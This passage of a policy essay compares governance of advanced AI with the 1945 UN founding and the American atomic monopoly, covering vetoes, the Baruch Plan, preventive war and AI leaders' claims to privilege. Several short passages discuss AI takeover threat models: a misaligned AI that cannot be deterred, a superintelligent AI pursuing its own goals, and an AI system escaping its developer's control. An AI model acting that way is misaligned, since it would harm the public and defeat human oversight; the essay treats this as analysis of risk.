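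Voting weights raise a similar problem. For a coalition of democracies that builds AGI, Forethought favours fixed, weighted votes, so that small countries do not get disproportionate power and no country can gain votes by rapidly multiplying its population, including any digital citizens. The partners' ability to check one another would depend on the weights. If the United States alone had enough votes to pass a measure, its voting-power index would be 100% and every partner's would be zero, however many seats they had.

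### How there could be only one AI leader

Forethought's note *AGI and World Government* gives an argument that the first project to build AGI might end up with no equal. The argument assumes that people can align AI, meaning that they can make it reliably act as they intend. The project then has to decide whose authority its AGI ultimately accepts. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board, which by default would also control the project's later systems.

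If a large enough intelligence explosion follows, the project gains a decisive strategic advantage unless others check it soon. It might still choose to give power back, for instance by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders, but no other founder could force it to.

The likelihood of a single leader depends on the speed, duration and concentration of the intelligence explosion. Faster progress makes a short lead count for more, but if progress soon levelled off, followers would still have time to catch up. The leading project would also have to manage without outsiders, such as foreign chip suppliers, who could slow it down or demand a share. Forethought thinks that an intelligence explosion is fairly likely and that one which is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated cannot be ruled out. That is a good reason to prepare for a single leader, but not a prediction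 that one will emerge.

According to Forethought, other states could still threaten to go to war or withhold chipmaking components to get access to the leader's model weights. This would be harder against a coalition, which would have more military force, fewer potential adversaries and perhaps control of the whole chip supply chain. A coalition of democracies would therefore add checks within the founding group while weakening those outside it. Forethought accepts this tradeoff partly because the partners could oppose any one government that became more authoritarian.

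### AI leads in 2026

No American AI company seems far enough ahead to ignore the others. OpenAI says its pause in September 2026 hurt its competitive position, which would be strange if its rivals were years behind. These companies can check one another in the market, but they do not amount to several founding states, because the same government has power over all of them. If the founders are to be states, the gap between the United States and China matters more.

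In May, Anthropic estimated in *2028* (2026) that the United States led China by "at least several months." It thought the United States and its allies might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic competes with those companies and has long campaigned for export controls, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but it has less reason to exaggerate how close Chinese models already are.

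The difference in computing power is much larger. Anthropic cites a forecast that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much AI computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the independent research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Comparing two sites doesn't measure the gap between the countries, but the result is consistent with the other estimates.

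China has so far stayed within several months of the United States in AI with far less computing hardware. Anthropic attributes the small gap to Chinese talent, loopholes in export controls and copying from American models. Whatever the mix of causes, the small gap is evidence that a lead in computing does not easily produce a single leader.

In 1945 the Soviet Union could check the United States with an economy less than a quarter as large, because it had an army that the United States, despite its wealth, could not remove without unacceptable losses. Two powers can therefore balance each other even when one has far more of a particular resource. The worry about AI is that computing power might turn into military power much faster than factories and farms did, and leave the weaker side with nothing comparable to the Soviet army.

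The most direct evidence on speed comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. A leader that kept up twice its follower's pace for a year would extend its lead by a year's worth of progress at the follower's speed. If the follower accelerated equally, it would stay the same number of months behind, but each month would represent a larger difference in ability.

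METR's estimate covers one company, so it does not show whether rivals have sped up as much. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate. Doubled speed makes the first step of Forethought's scenario more credible, but it is still far too slow for a few months' lead to let one project overpower everyone else. Nobody knows how long the doubling will last.

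For now, two states could plausibly found an order as AI leaders, and the United States is the stronger. That is closer to the balance of power in 1945 than to rule by one power. But Forethought's argument is about what happens after AGI, when progress might be many times faster, and today's gaps are weak evidence about that period.

### Deterrence between AI rivals

Nuclear weapons let some states check an AI leader even if they can't keep up in AI. Russia is well behind in AI but could still destroy American cities, as could China. To dominate everyone else, an AI leader would have to neutralize these arsenals, including the missiles on submarines at sea. Until someone can carry out the bloodless disarmament that Forethought imagines, a nuclear state can resist conquest.

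It is much less clear that a nuclear state could force its way into a founding. Other states would believe a threat to retaliate against an invasion, but not a threat to start a nuclear war over a new organization's voting rules, unless the nuclear state thought that losing the argument meant losing its independence.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a more limited form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect a state to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominance through AI. The sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks on a training project and escalate to bombing data centres if those failed. If each side expects this, neither has much to gain from seeking dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers because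 sabotage is relatively easy.

Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), doubts the comparison between AI sabotage and nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can retaliate. With AI, a state would have to strike first, based on an estimate of how far along its rival was. It might overlook a secret project or attack a harmless one. If a project had copies of its models elsewhere, sabotage might only delay it.

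The quarrel of June 1945 gives some reason to take these doubts seriously. The great powers had an agreed text, minutes of the meeting where they had agreed it, and delegations in the same city. They still needed three weeks and a conversation in the Kremlin to find out what Stalin would accept. A government deciding whether to attack a data centre during an intelligence explosion might have much less time and no agreed text.

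Gunitsky (2026) raises a different problem in *We're all going to die?*, which is that an AI system may be impossible to deter. Nuclear deterrence works because states have cities, people and territory to lose. A misaligned AI system has none of these, and threatening to switch it off works only if it anticipates the punishment and values its own continued existence. This matters if a leader loses control of its own AI, because a rival's threats could then deter the government but not the system causing the harm. The problem doesn't apply to deterrence between governments, which do have cities to lose.

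Even if sabotage deters, it is a cruder check than the founders had in 1945. The Soviet Union could hold up the Charter by having its ambassador refuse, and could then change its mind without losing much. A state that blocks its rival by wrecking a data centre risks a war each time. The threat of sabotage could still push the United States and China to negotiate limits before either gets too far ahead. It would be much weaker once one of them could protect its data centres or finish the work before the other noticed.

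## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, twenty days after the Charter was signed. No other country had one until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Those four years are the nearest historical test of what a single technological leader does with its lead. The United States proposed a new international order for atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. The United States did not conquer the Soviet Union or dictate terms to it.

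### A charter written before the bomb

John Foster Dulles advised the American delegation at San Francisco and later became Secretary of State. Responsible Statecraft's *A tragic illusion* (2020) quotes his 1953 description of the Charter as "a pre-atomic-age charter" that was "obsolete before it actually came into force". He said the delegates would have written much firmer and more realistic provisions on disarmament if they had known about the bomb. The remark probably comes from his August 1953 address to the American Bar Association in Boston, which the State Department published as *U. S. Constitution and U. N. Charter* (1953).

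Most delegates to the San Francisco conference knew nothing about the atomic bomb project, but a few top officials knew a good deal. Truman learned of it in April 1945, and according to Responsible Statecraft, his Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, advised him to postpone the conference until they understood what the bomb would mean. Soviet spies were also reporting on the project. But the bomb was of little use in the bargaining at San Francisco because it was still secret and untested.

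Dulles's guess about what the delegates would have done is doubtful. In 1946 the same great powers knew about the bomb, and they spent six months failing to agree on what to do about it. If they had known in May 1945, they might have written stronger rules or failed to agree on a Charter at all. This makes Forethought's wish to hold its convention before anyone has an overwhelming lead in AI look more sensible, since the founders of 1945 also settled their rules before one of them had the new weapon.

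### Why the bomb did not bring control

The United States had about seven atomic bombs in January 1946, 13 at the end of 1947, 50 in 1948 and more than 100 in 1949, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early efforts to govern nuclear weapons. The arsenal was therefore smallest when the Soviet Union was furthest from having a bomb, and it became large at about the time the monopoly ended.

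Hardly anyone in Washington knew these numbers. A military plan of January 1946 assumed that 196 bombs were available, roughly 28 times the real figure. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were. Secrecy also hampered the air force's preparations, as General Curtis LeMay complained, because its planners did not know how many bombs they had or what kind.

Using the bombs would have been difficult. The United States had trouble assembling and delivering them. Soviet atomic sites were far apart, American planners knew too little to choose targets well, and Soviet radar, fighters and anti-aircraft guns were improving. A strike might have missed much of the Soviet programme and still started a general war.

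In such a war, the Soviet army could have retaliated in Europe. It had shrunk from about 500 divisions at the end of the Second World War to 175, but the remaining divisions had more firepower and could move faster. The Western powers had 375,000 occupation troops in Germany and Austria and another 400,000 men elsewhere in western Europe, not counting Britain. American planners expected the Soviet Union to overrun much of Europe and parts of Asia and hold them for at least a year. Zaidi and Dafoe crudely estimate that the war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens, hundreds of thousands or even millions of people in allied countries, and tens of thousands of American soldiers. Most of the victims outside the Soviet population would therefore have been people the United States was trying to protect.

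Truman gave in to American voters who wanted the troops home. Demobilization made a war against the Soviet Union harder to win. It also made the bomb harder to give up, because with fewer soldiers in Europe, the United States came to rely on atomic weapons to deter Soviet troops. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* uses this reliance to explain why the United States would not surrender the weapons without firm controls.

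Threats short of war did not achieve much either. James Byrnes, who succeeded Stettinius as Secretary of State, at first took a hard line and expected the bomb to strengthen his position. By the end of 1945 he had concluded that it was not helping in his talks with the Soviet Union, and he came to support a plan for sharing control. Stalin does not seem to have been very frightened of the bomb. He expected to catch up, or to compensate with larger conventional forces. An American threat to destroy a city over, say, the government of Romania would also have been hard to make believable.

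### The argument for striking first

Some Americans and Britons, including the air force generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and LeMay, wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening to bomb the Soviet Union's atomic facilities unless it accepted the American plan for atomic control. The political scientist James Burnham wanted to try subversion first, then air strikes if that failed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who usually supported peace movements, wanted to threaten war as part of a plan for lasting peace, though someone who heard him speak remembered him calling outright for a nuclear attack.

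Preventive war was respectable enough to be discussed on the radio. In a June 1946 broadcast, printed as *The United Nations and the Bomb*, the chemist Harold Urey named three possible courses: do nothing, attack at once while no other country had the bomb, or secure international control. He listed an attack as an option without advocating it, and he expected the United States to do nothing.

Advocates of preventive war argued that the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb, that two hostile nuclear powers would eventually fight, and that such a war would be far worse than one fought immediately. The predicted war has not happened in more than 75 years, although it was not foolish to expect it in 1946. The argument also assumed that an attack would stop the Soviet programme, and the United States could not be sure its arsenal was capable of that.

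Advocates of a preventive attack on the Soviet Union lost the argument for several reasons besides the military ones. The public was tired of war, and some policymakers thought an unprovoked attack was contrary to American principles. Many policymakers also worried more about Soviet expansion than about a Soviet bomb, and they believed they could contain that expansion with diplomacy, alliances and economic aid to Europe.

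Overconfidence also mattered, because officials who expected the monopoly to last a decade felt less urgency about starting a terrible war. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, compared Soviet with American industry as "oxcart-versus-automobile". One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and many officials opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. Zaidi and Dafoe find that public support for preventive war grew appreciably only after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb and the best opportunity had passed.

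They think a strike might have become a realistic option if American leaders had been more alarmed and had known better where to aim. It is therefore hard to say how much of the American restraint was moral. Because the United States lacked the means to disarm the Soviet Union, its restraint is weak evidence of how a government with such means would act.

### What Baruch offered

The other way to use the monopoly was to trade it for an international order. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly set it up the next month, with the Security Council's members and Canada on it. The first detailed American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, followed in March 1946. A group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of it. They thought that inspectors alone could not catch a country determined to cheat, so they wanted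 an international authority to own the world's supply of bomb material and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants among several countries so that no country would have a large advantage if the system collapsed.

The report relied on "denatured" fuel that supposedly could not be used in a bomb. States would keep civilian power stations, and the authority would supply them with this fuel. Other scientists soon objected that denaturing was speculative, and it has never worked.

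Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the Commission, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch didn't want merely to present someone else's report. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), which he presented on 14 June, left more of the mining and refining to private companies than that report had. It also required that violators always be punished and that no permanent member be able to veto the punishment.

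*Evatt to Chifley and Makin* records that he was also specific about the order of events. The control system had to be working, with penalties in force, before the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had as the treaty prescribed, and hand over its full technical knowledge. Because the plan began with a survey of raw materials in the Soviet Union, the Soviets would have to give up secrets before the Americans gave up weapons.

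Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards: the Americans did not know how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. Baruch, he argued, was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have left the process partway through and lost little.

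Andrei Gromyko answered on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the order and put disarmament first. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Violations would be crimes against humanity, but each state would set the penalties in its own law. Two committees under the Security Council would handle compliance and the exchange of information, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so it would have to destroy them before finding out whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

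A better timetable might have narrowed the gap between the two sides, but it probably would not have closed it, because any step that made one side feel safe exposed the other. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed where the Soviet plants were, which American bomber crews did not know.

### Removing the veto, and the vote

Baruch's rule on punishment would have taken away the American veto as well as the Soviet one, but the United States seldom needed its veto because it usually had a majority in the UN. Stalin would have had to give up his where his country was weakest. The Soviet physicist D. V. Skobeltsyn, who advised his country's delegation, expected that any international control body would in practice be American.

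The two sides came closer on the veto than their speeches suggested. By December, Gromyko accepted that the inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote, but he still insisted on a veto over punishment. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought Baruch's demand to remove that veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. They were probably right, but Baruch had stressed the demand so much in public that he had little room to drop it.

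On 30 December 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to nothing in favour of the plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) gives this count in *1946*, a report for the New York Herald Tribune. A cable sent that evening by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), has the same figures, and so does Truman (1947), in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch as U.S. Representative*. Later accounts disagree about what happened. Van der Merwe and Hadshar write that the plan failed because of a Soviet veto. Zaidi and Dafoe have the right count but place the vote in the Security Council and treat the abstentions as an effective veto.

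The Commission adopted the report with the votes of ten members, the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. On 22 June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed an American resolution on the Commission's work in the Security Council, where State Department records show a vote of nine to two. That November the General Assembly approved the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, but the approval had no practical effect.

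Whether the Soviet Union abstained or vetoed hardly matters in a sense, because the Baruch Plan required a treaty, and a treaty without the Soviet Union would not have bound the one country likely to build a bomb next. Lord Halifax had declined to use a majority that excluded the Soviet Union in June 1945, but Baruch went ahead with one.

It is harder to say whether a fairer plan would have worked. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will see any similar AI proposal the same way. The plan did look like that, but this may not be why it failed. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb in August 1945 and did not want foreign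 inspectors in the country. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, though they did not necessarily believe agreement was possible or even desirable.

The Americans were not wholly sincere either. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had lost whatever hope it had by mid-1946 and, like the Soviets, kept negotiating mainly for propaganda. They think there were more than enough reasons for the talks to fail. Because neither side tried very hard, the failure does not show that a leader can never trade its lead for an agreement. But the monopoly clearly did not make agreement easier, since it gave the United States a reason to disarm last and the Soviet Union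 a reason to sign nothing until it had caught up.

### Bostrom on unused advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asks whether a power with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to create what he calls a singleton, a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. He suggests that the United States may have had such an advantage after 1945, or could have obtained one. It could have built bombs as fast as possible and threatened, or attacked, any country that started a nuclear programme. Or it could have used its bombs to bargain for a strong world government, something like a UN without vetoes that alone held nuclear weapons. The stockpile figures better support the more cautious version of his claim, that the United States could have obtained the advantage but did not yet have it.

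Bostrom then gives several reasons why a human organization might not use such an advantage. Most people and governments do not want ever more resources at any risk. A state in a comfortable position will rarely stake its whole territory on a small chance of a much larger one. People also often follow rules, habits and roles instead of working out which action has the highest expected payoff. They may be confused, or unsure whether they have the advantage. A government needs many officials and soldiers to go along with a takeover, and some may refuse or turn on their leaders. A takeover can also kill many people and cost a lot of money.

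Most of these reasons have a counterpart in the American case. Truman did not know how many bombs he had, the armed services quarrelled over who should control them, and the public would not have supported another war, which would have caused enormous harm in Europe.

Bostrom's main worry is a superintelligent AI acting on its own goals, and these considerations might restrain such an AI much less. A government or company that controls a superintelligent AI is an intermediate case. Its leaders would still have human wants and scruples, but their AI might estimate their chances fairly accurately and do the work of the soldiers and officials whose refusal would otherwise stop them. The reasons for restraint that depend on ignorance and on needing other people would therefore weaken first, and restraint would depend more on the leaders' character and on any limits they had accepted in advance.

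### How an AI lead differs from the bomb

An AI lead could grow much faster than the American atomic lead did. The American arsenal took more than two years to grow from about seven bombs to 50, because each bomb needed scarce material from enormous plants. A company can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow, and the copies can help build the next model. The bomb's value levels off once each side can retaliate after an attack, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. Both differences favour the leader. Speed could also make the leader more aggressive. American officials thought they had years and felt no need to hurry, but an AI leader that measures its lead in months might decide it must act now or not at all.

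AI is also far more useful than the atomic bomb short of war. The United States could do little with the bomb except destroy something or threaten to. An AI leader can sell or withhold access, run cyberattacks of any size, and improve its own industry and army. This again favours the leader, which could put pressure on others in small, believable steps. It could also make a founding more agreeable to them, since the leader would have benefits to share. But the leader would find its lead much harder to give up. Baruch could offer to dispose of the bombs and keep atomic energy for peaceful use. With AI, the same model may design both medicines and weapons, so the leader may have no separate weapon to offer to give up.

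Disarming rivals could be harder for an AI leader than it would have been for the United States in some ways, and easier in others. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons, yet the United States still could not be sure of destroying its atomic programme. An AI leader's main rivals already have nuclear arsenals, so it starts from a worse position. But the Americans' trouble was partly that they didn't know where to aim, and AI may be very good at finding hidden things in large amounts of data. The bloodless disarmament that Forethought imagines would also remove much of what made preventive war repellent in the 1940s.

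Theft is easier with AI, which favours the followers. The Soviet Union got a great deal of help from spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, and from an official American account of the bomb project, which the Soviet secret police had translated and printed in 30,000 copies. It still had to find uranium and build reactors, and by one historian's estimate it spent more than the United States had. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only the chips to run it. Hatz reports an argument by Toby Ord, a philosopher who has studied the Manhattan Project, that the key ideas in AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind even if security were as tight as at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb.

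Stolen technology loses its value sooner when the leader is advancing quickly. The Soviet Union based its first bomb on stolen American designs, and a copy of a 1945 bomb could still destroy a city in 1949. A stolen AI model might be out of date within months, and a thief with far fewer chips would have trouble improving it at the leader's pace. To keep up, a rival would then need to steal repeatedly, or steal the methods along with the model.

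## Privilege justified by a shared war

At San Francisco the great powers had to explain why five states should have permanent seats and vetoes in an organization based on the equality of its members. They and their supporters gave three reasons: these states had sacrificed a great deal to win the war, they would have to enforce the peace afterwards, and no organization could work without them. Speakers often mixed these reasons, but each would justify a different list of states and a different amount of privilege.

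### The reasons given in 1945

The four sponsoring governments officially defended the veto in a joint statement on voting, issued on 7 June 1945 in answer to the smaller states' questions about it. France also subscribed to the statement, according to the United Nations study of Article 27, which reprints the text. Most of the statement explains which decisions the veto covers, but towards the end the sponsors justified it. They wrote that because the permanent members had "primary responsibilities", nobody could expect them to accept a duty to act in so serious a matter after a decision they had not agreed to. They added that the veto was not a new right, since permanent members of the League's Council had always had one. They acknowledged that every other member of that Council had one too, so the change was that the smaller states lost theirs.

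The sponsors did not mention the war dead or anyone's share in the victory. At Yalta, as James recounts, Molotov did say that Lithuania, Byelorussia and Ukraine "had borne the greatest sacrifices in the war", but he was asking for seats in the General Assembly, not for a veto. In his opening address to the conference, published by the Truman Library (1945), Truman reminded the delegates that each of their countries had its own dead, and said that every nation in the fight was giving "according to its ability and opportunity". He described the great states' "special responsibility to enforce the peace" as a responsibility to serve the peoples of the world and not dominate them.

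At San Francisco, Molotov said that the League of Nations had lacked the power to stop aggressors and that nobody had paid proper attention to Soviet warnings before the war, according to *MOLOTOV SPEAKS*, a report in New Zealand's digital newspaper archive, Papers Past. This was partly a claim of merit, since his country had supposedly seen the danger first. The claim was weak, because in 1939 the Soviet Union had agreed with Germany to divide Poland.

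The Charter gives little justification for the position of the five permanent members. Article 24 gives "primary responsibility" for peace to the Security Council as a whole, and Article 43 asks every UN member to make armed forces available. The five do have some duties of their own. Their chiefs of staff form the committee that was to direct UN forces, and Article 106 required the five to consult on joint action until those forces existed. But Article 23 names them as permanent members without a reason or a condition, while it tells the Assembly to choose the elected members with special regard to their contribution to peace.

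### Sacrifice and the war's losses

The table gives rough numbers for the five and for four other allies. The figures for Soviet, American and British forces in 1945 are Harrison's. The rest are rounded from commonly cited estimates, and historians still dispute the death tolls for China, Poland and Yugoslavia.

| | Deaths | Share of prewar population | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 27 million | 14% | 12.1 million |
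| China | 14 to 20 million | 3 to 4% | 4 million or more |
| France | 600,000 | 1.5% | 1.3 million |
| Britain | 450,000 | 1% | 5.1 million |
| United States | 410,000 | 0.3% | 11.4 million |
| Poland | 5.6 to 6 million | 16 to 17% | 600,000, in two separate armies |
| Yugoslavia | 1 million | 6 to 7% | 800,000 |
| India | 87,000 soldiers | under 0.1% | 2.5 million |
| Canada | 45,000 | 0.4% | 1.1 million over the whole war |

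Wartime sacrifice did not determine which countries got permanent seats. Poland would have had one of the best claims on that basis, but it was not at the conference. Yugoslavia got no permanent seat, though it lost about as many people as Britain and France combined, from a much smaller population. The United States got one, though it lost a smaller share of its people than Canada, which did not.

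Deaths are a poor measure of contribution. Many of Poland's dead were civilians, most of them murdered under German occupation, and their deaths did not bring victory closer. American factories and ships did a great deal to win the war, though comparatively few Americans died. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain clearly contributed the most. The German army suffered most of its losses fighting the Soviet Union, so the Soviet claim is strong on either measure. France does not have a strong claim on either measure. Germany had defeated it in 1940, and its army in 1945 depended heavily on American equipment.

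India's case is a problem for the idea that privilege should reward contribution to the war. India raised what is often called the largest volunteer army in history. The war also worsened a famine in Bengal in 1943 that killed two to three million people, whose deaths are not included in the table. But the British viceroy had taken India into the war in 1939 without consulting its elected politicians. India signed the Charter as a separate member while still under British rule, but Britain received a permanent seat and India did not.

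The shared war probably also helped the five by giving smaller states a reason to trust them for a while, though not necessarily to reward them permanently. None of the five had just been the enemy of most of the states that had to accept their privileges, and the invitation rules had kept the actual enemies out. The allies also had some practice in working together. In his closing address (Truman Library, 1945), Truman pointed to their pooled resources and combined command, and to wartime agreements on relief, food, finance and aviation.

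### The duty to enforce peace

Senator Connally made the argument from duty when he said that the United States should keep the right to say no because it would have to supply most of the resources and manpower. His argument has some merit, since it would be unfair, and probably useless, for a majority of states that risk very little to order one state to send its soldiers to war.

Evatt accepted the argument but thought it applied only to enforcement. James quotes him as saying that he did not mind a veto "in a shooting-match", where the big powers would have to do the shooting, but objected to "a veto on a talking match". A state that bears the burden of enforcement needs a say over it, but does not obviously need the power to block an investigation or a recommendation. Each of the five could block both unless it was a party to the dispute.

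The great powers also wanted the veto for reasons unrelated to duty. In January 1945 Roosevelt worried about what would happen if the Council took up a dispute between the United States and Mexico and the United States had no vote. A French diplomat cabled Paris that the veto might sometimes be a nuisance but could also keep the Council from "meddling unduly" in France's affairs. During the San Francisco conference, French troops entered Lebanon and Syria without either government's consent.

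The sponsors had said in June 1945 that nobody should assume the permanent members would wilfully use the veto to obstruct. Voting lists compiled by the United Nations show, however, that by the end of 1952 Soviet vetoes had blocked membership for Ireland, Portugal, Italy, Austria, Finland, Ceylon and Nepal, among others. In March 1953 another Soviet veto stopped the Council from recommending the Canadian diplomat Lester Pearson as Secretary-General. The Soviet Union had its reasons, since the Western powers had also been opposing its candidates for membership, but admitting Nepal would not have required it to send troops to war.

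UN members never concluded the agreements that were to supply the Security Council with forces. The United States did carry most of the foreign burden in Korea from 1950, so the duty was partly real. But the five permanent members kept their full privilege even though the military burden meant to justify it remained mostly optional.

### Who was indispensable

In the final debates Connally held up a copy of the draft Charter and told the delegates they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they could also say "We tore up the charter!" He then ripped the copy to pieces. On another occasion he said that the United States could make an alliance with Britain and Russia and be done with it. The committee approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

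This was more a threat than a claim of merit, and its factual basis was sound. The League of Nations, which the United States never joined, had failed. James concludes that the United Nations could not have existed with fewer than three vetoes. Stalin would have preferred two, and Roosevelt for a time wanted a sixth permanent seat for Brazil.

France and China got their seats partly because stronger allies pressed for them, Britain for France and the United States for China. Van der Merwe and Hadshar say Britain wanted to balance American influence. According to James, it also wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union in Europe and a second colonial empire on the Council. Stettinius courted the reluctant French in the weeks before the conference. In the account that James quotes, France's acceptance deprived the smaller states of a possible leader, and their campaign against the veto gradually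 collapsed as a result.

China could also have argued from sacrifice. It had been fighting Japan since 1937 and had lost more people than any country except the Soviet Union. But China also needed a sponsor. If sacrifice had been enough, Poland and Yugoslavia would have had a case too.

### Canada's functional principle

Canada proposed a different way to match privilege to contribution. Under its functional principle, as an article in the Canadian journal Policy Options explains, a state's role in a decision should depend on how much the matter concerns it and how much it can contribute. The ranking of states would then vary with the subject. A large grain producer like Canada would rank high in an organization for food, whatever the size of its army. Even on security, Canada argued, "middle powers" could do far more than Haiti or Iceland, so states did not divide simply into great powers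 and everyone else.

The newspaper report *WORLD SECURITY*, in Papers Past, records that Prime Minister Mackenzie King told the Canadian parliament in March 1945 that a state's position should correspond to the functions it could perform. He meant this to narrow the gap between the great powers and the rest while leaving sovereign equality intact. The principle also clearly benefited Canada. Boehm (1983), in *Towards principled influence*, describes it as an aspiration to global influence in proportion to Canada's wartime contributions, which makes it sound like a reward. King's version is about what a state can do next. The two versions gave the same result in 1945, when Canada had recently done a great deal and could still do it, but they would give different results as the war receded.

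The Canadians did not press hard against the veto itself, because they thought the great powers would not join without it, and concentrated instead on two smaller changes. The test of contribution in Article 23 came largely from them, although Britain suggested the final wording, which added geographical balance to satisfy Latin American states, Egypt and the Philippines. Article 44 lets a state that is not on the Council take part in decisions about the use of its own troops. That article comes closest to a pure functional rule, because the privilege comes from a particular burden and lasts only as long as that burden does.

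The General Assembly has since given more weight to geography than to contribution when electing members of the Security Council. In January 1946, Canada failed to win a seat on the first Council, while Australia, which had attacked the great powers' privileges much more loudly than Canada had, won one.

A functional rule for the permanent seats would have been harder to write and apply. States would have quarrelled over how to measure contribution, and a great power might have refused to join if it could lose its seat later. But the Canadian idea shows that the founders could have made a state's privilege depend on its continued contribution.

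### What AI leaders could claim

An AI leader could present its investments and inventions as a sacrifice. Investors put enormous sums into AI companies before anyone knew whether the systems would repay them, and researchers spent years on methods that might have failed. If the results include new medicines and cheap expertise for everyone, people all over the world will benefit from risks that others took. A state could make a similar claim if it educated the researchers, protected the companies and supplied the electricity.

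AI development differs from the allied war effort in ways that weaken this claim. The signatories of the 1942 declaration had pledged their full resources to a common fight, while AI companies compete, keep their methods secret from one another, and expect to profit. That is a respectable way to develop a technology, but the expected profit is already a reward for investors, just as a drug company is paid for a valuable medicine without also getting a permanent vote on its customers' laws.

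AI leaders also did not produce these systems alone. They trained the systems on text and images made by many millions of people, few of whom had agreed to it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over roughly half a million books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. About 49,000 online workers labelled ImageNet, the collection of photographs behind an important advance in image recognition in 2012. Canadian research funding, much of it public, supported work on neural networks when few others were interested. A reward for contribution would have to reach many people and countries outside the leading companies. These contributors might see the credit go to others, as the Indian soldiers of 1945 did.

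For AI companies, the counterpart of the great powers' duty to enforce peace is stewardship of their systems. Companies at the frontier know their systems best and can monitor, correct or withhold them. An international body that could order a company to release a model against its own safety judgement might do serious harm. A leading company could therefore borrow the great powers' reasoning of June 1945 and argue that it should be able to refuse decisions that it would have to carry out and would be blamed for if they went wrong.

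The great powers of 1945 offered protection mainly against aggressors like those they had just defeated, whereas AI leaders would be offering to manage a danger they are producing themselves. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies went on building more capable systems. They may have been right that less careful developers would otherwise take the lead, although each developer can say this about the others. But people in Kenya or Peru bear part of the risk without having agreed to it, while most of the wartime allies had at least joined a common cause. Evatt's objection also applies, because a steward might need a veto over how others handle its models but not over whether they may investigate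 an accident.

Indispensability is the easiest claim to defend. Rules for frontier AI would miss much of what they were meant to control if they left out the United States or China, or if the leading American companies ignored them. The claim is weaker for a company than for a state, because a company's home government could compel it to comply or take it over. It also lasts only as long as the lead does. A company could be essential to an agreement one year and fall well behind within a few more, so being essential is a good reason to include it in the talks but not to give it a permanent office. The examples of France and China in 1945 also suggest that a state whose participation is essential may bring in friends whose participation is not.

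### A leader that prevents a catastrophe

AI leaders might gain a better claim to privilege than they have now. Suppose one of them detected an AI system spreading out of control and stopped it at great expense, or gave up a commanding lead so that others could agree on safety rules. It would have made a sacrifice for people outside its borders, and they would owe it something. Its claim would then be much closer to the one the Soviet Union or the United States could make in 1945.

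An AI leader that stopped its own escaped system would deserve less credit than one that stopped someone else's, because it would have caused the danger itself. If many governments had helped, they would share the credit, and the list of privileged states would grow in the way Canada wanted. The benefit of stopping such a system would also be harder to see than the benefit of winning the war. Everyone at San Francisco had lived through the war, but people could doubt whether a catastrophe that never happened was ever likely, and the leader may hold most of the evidence.

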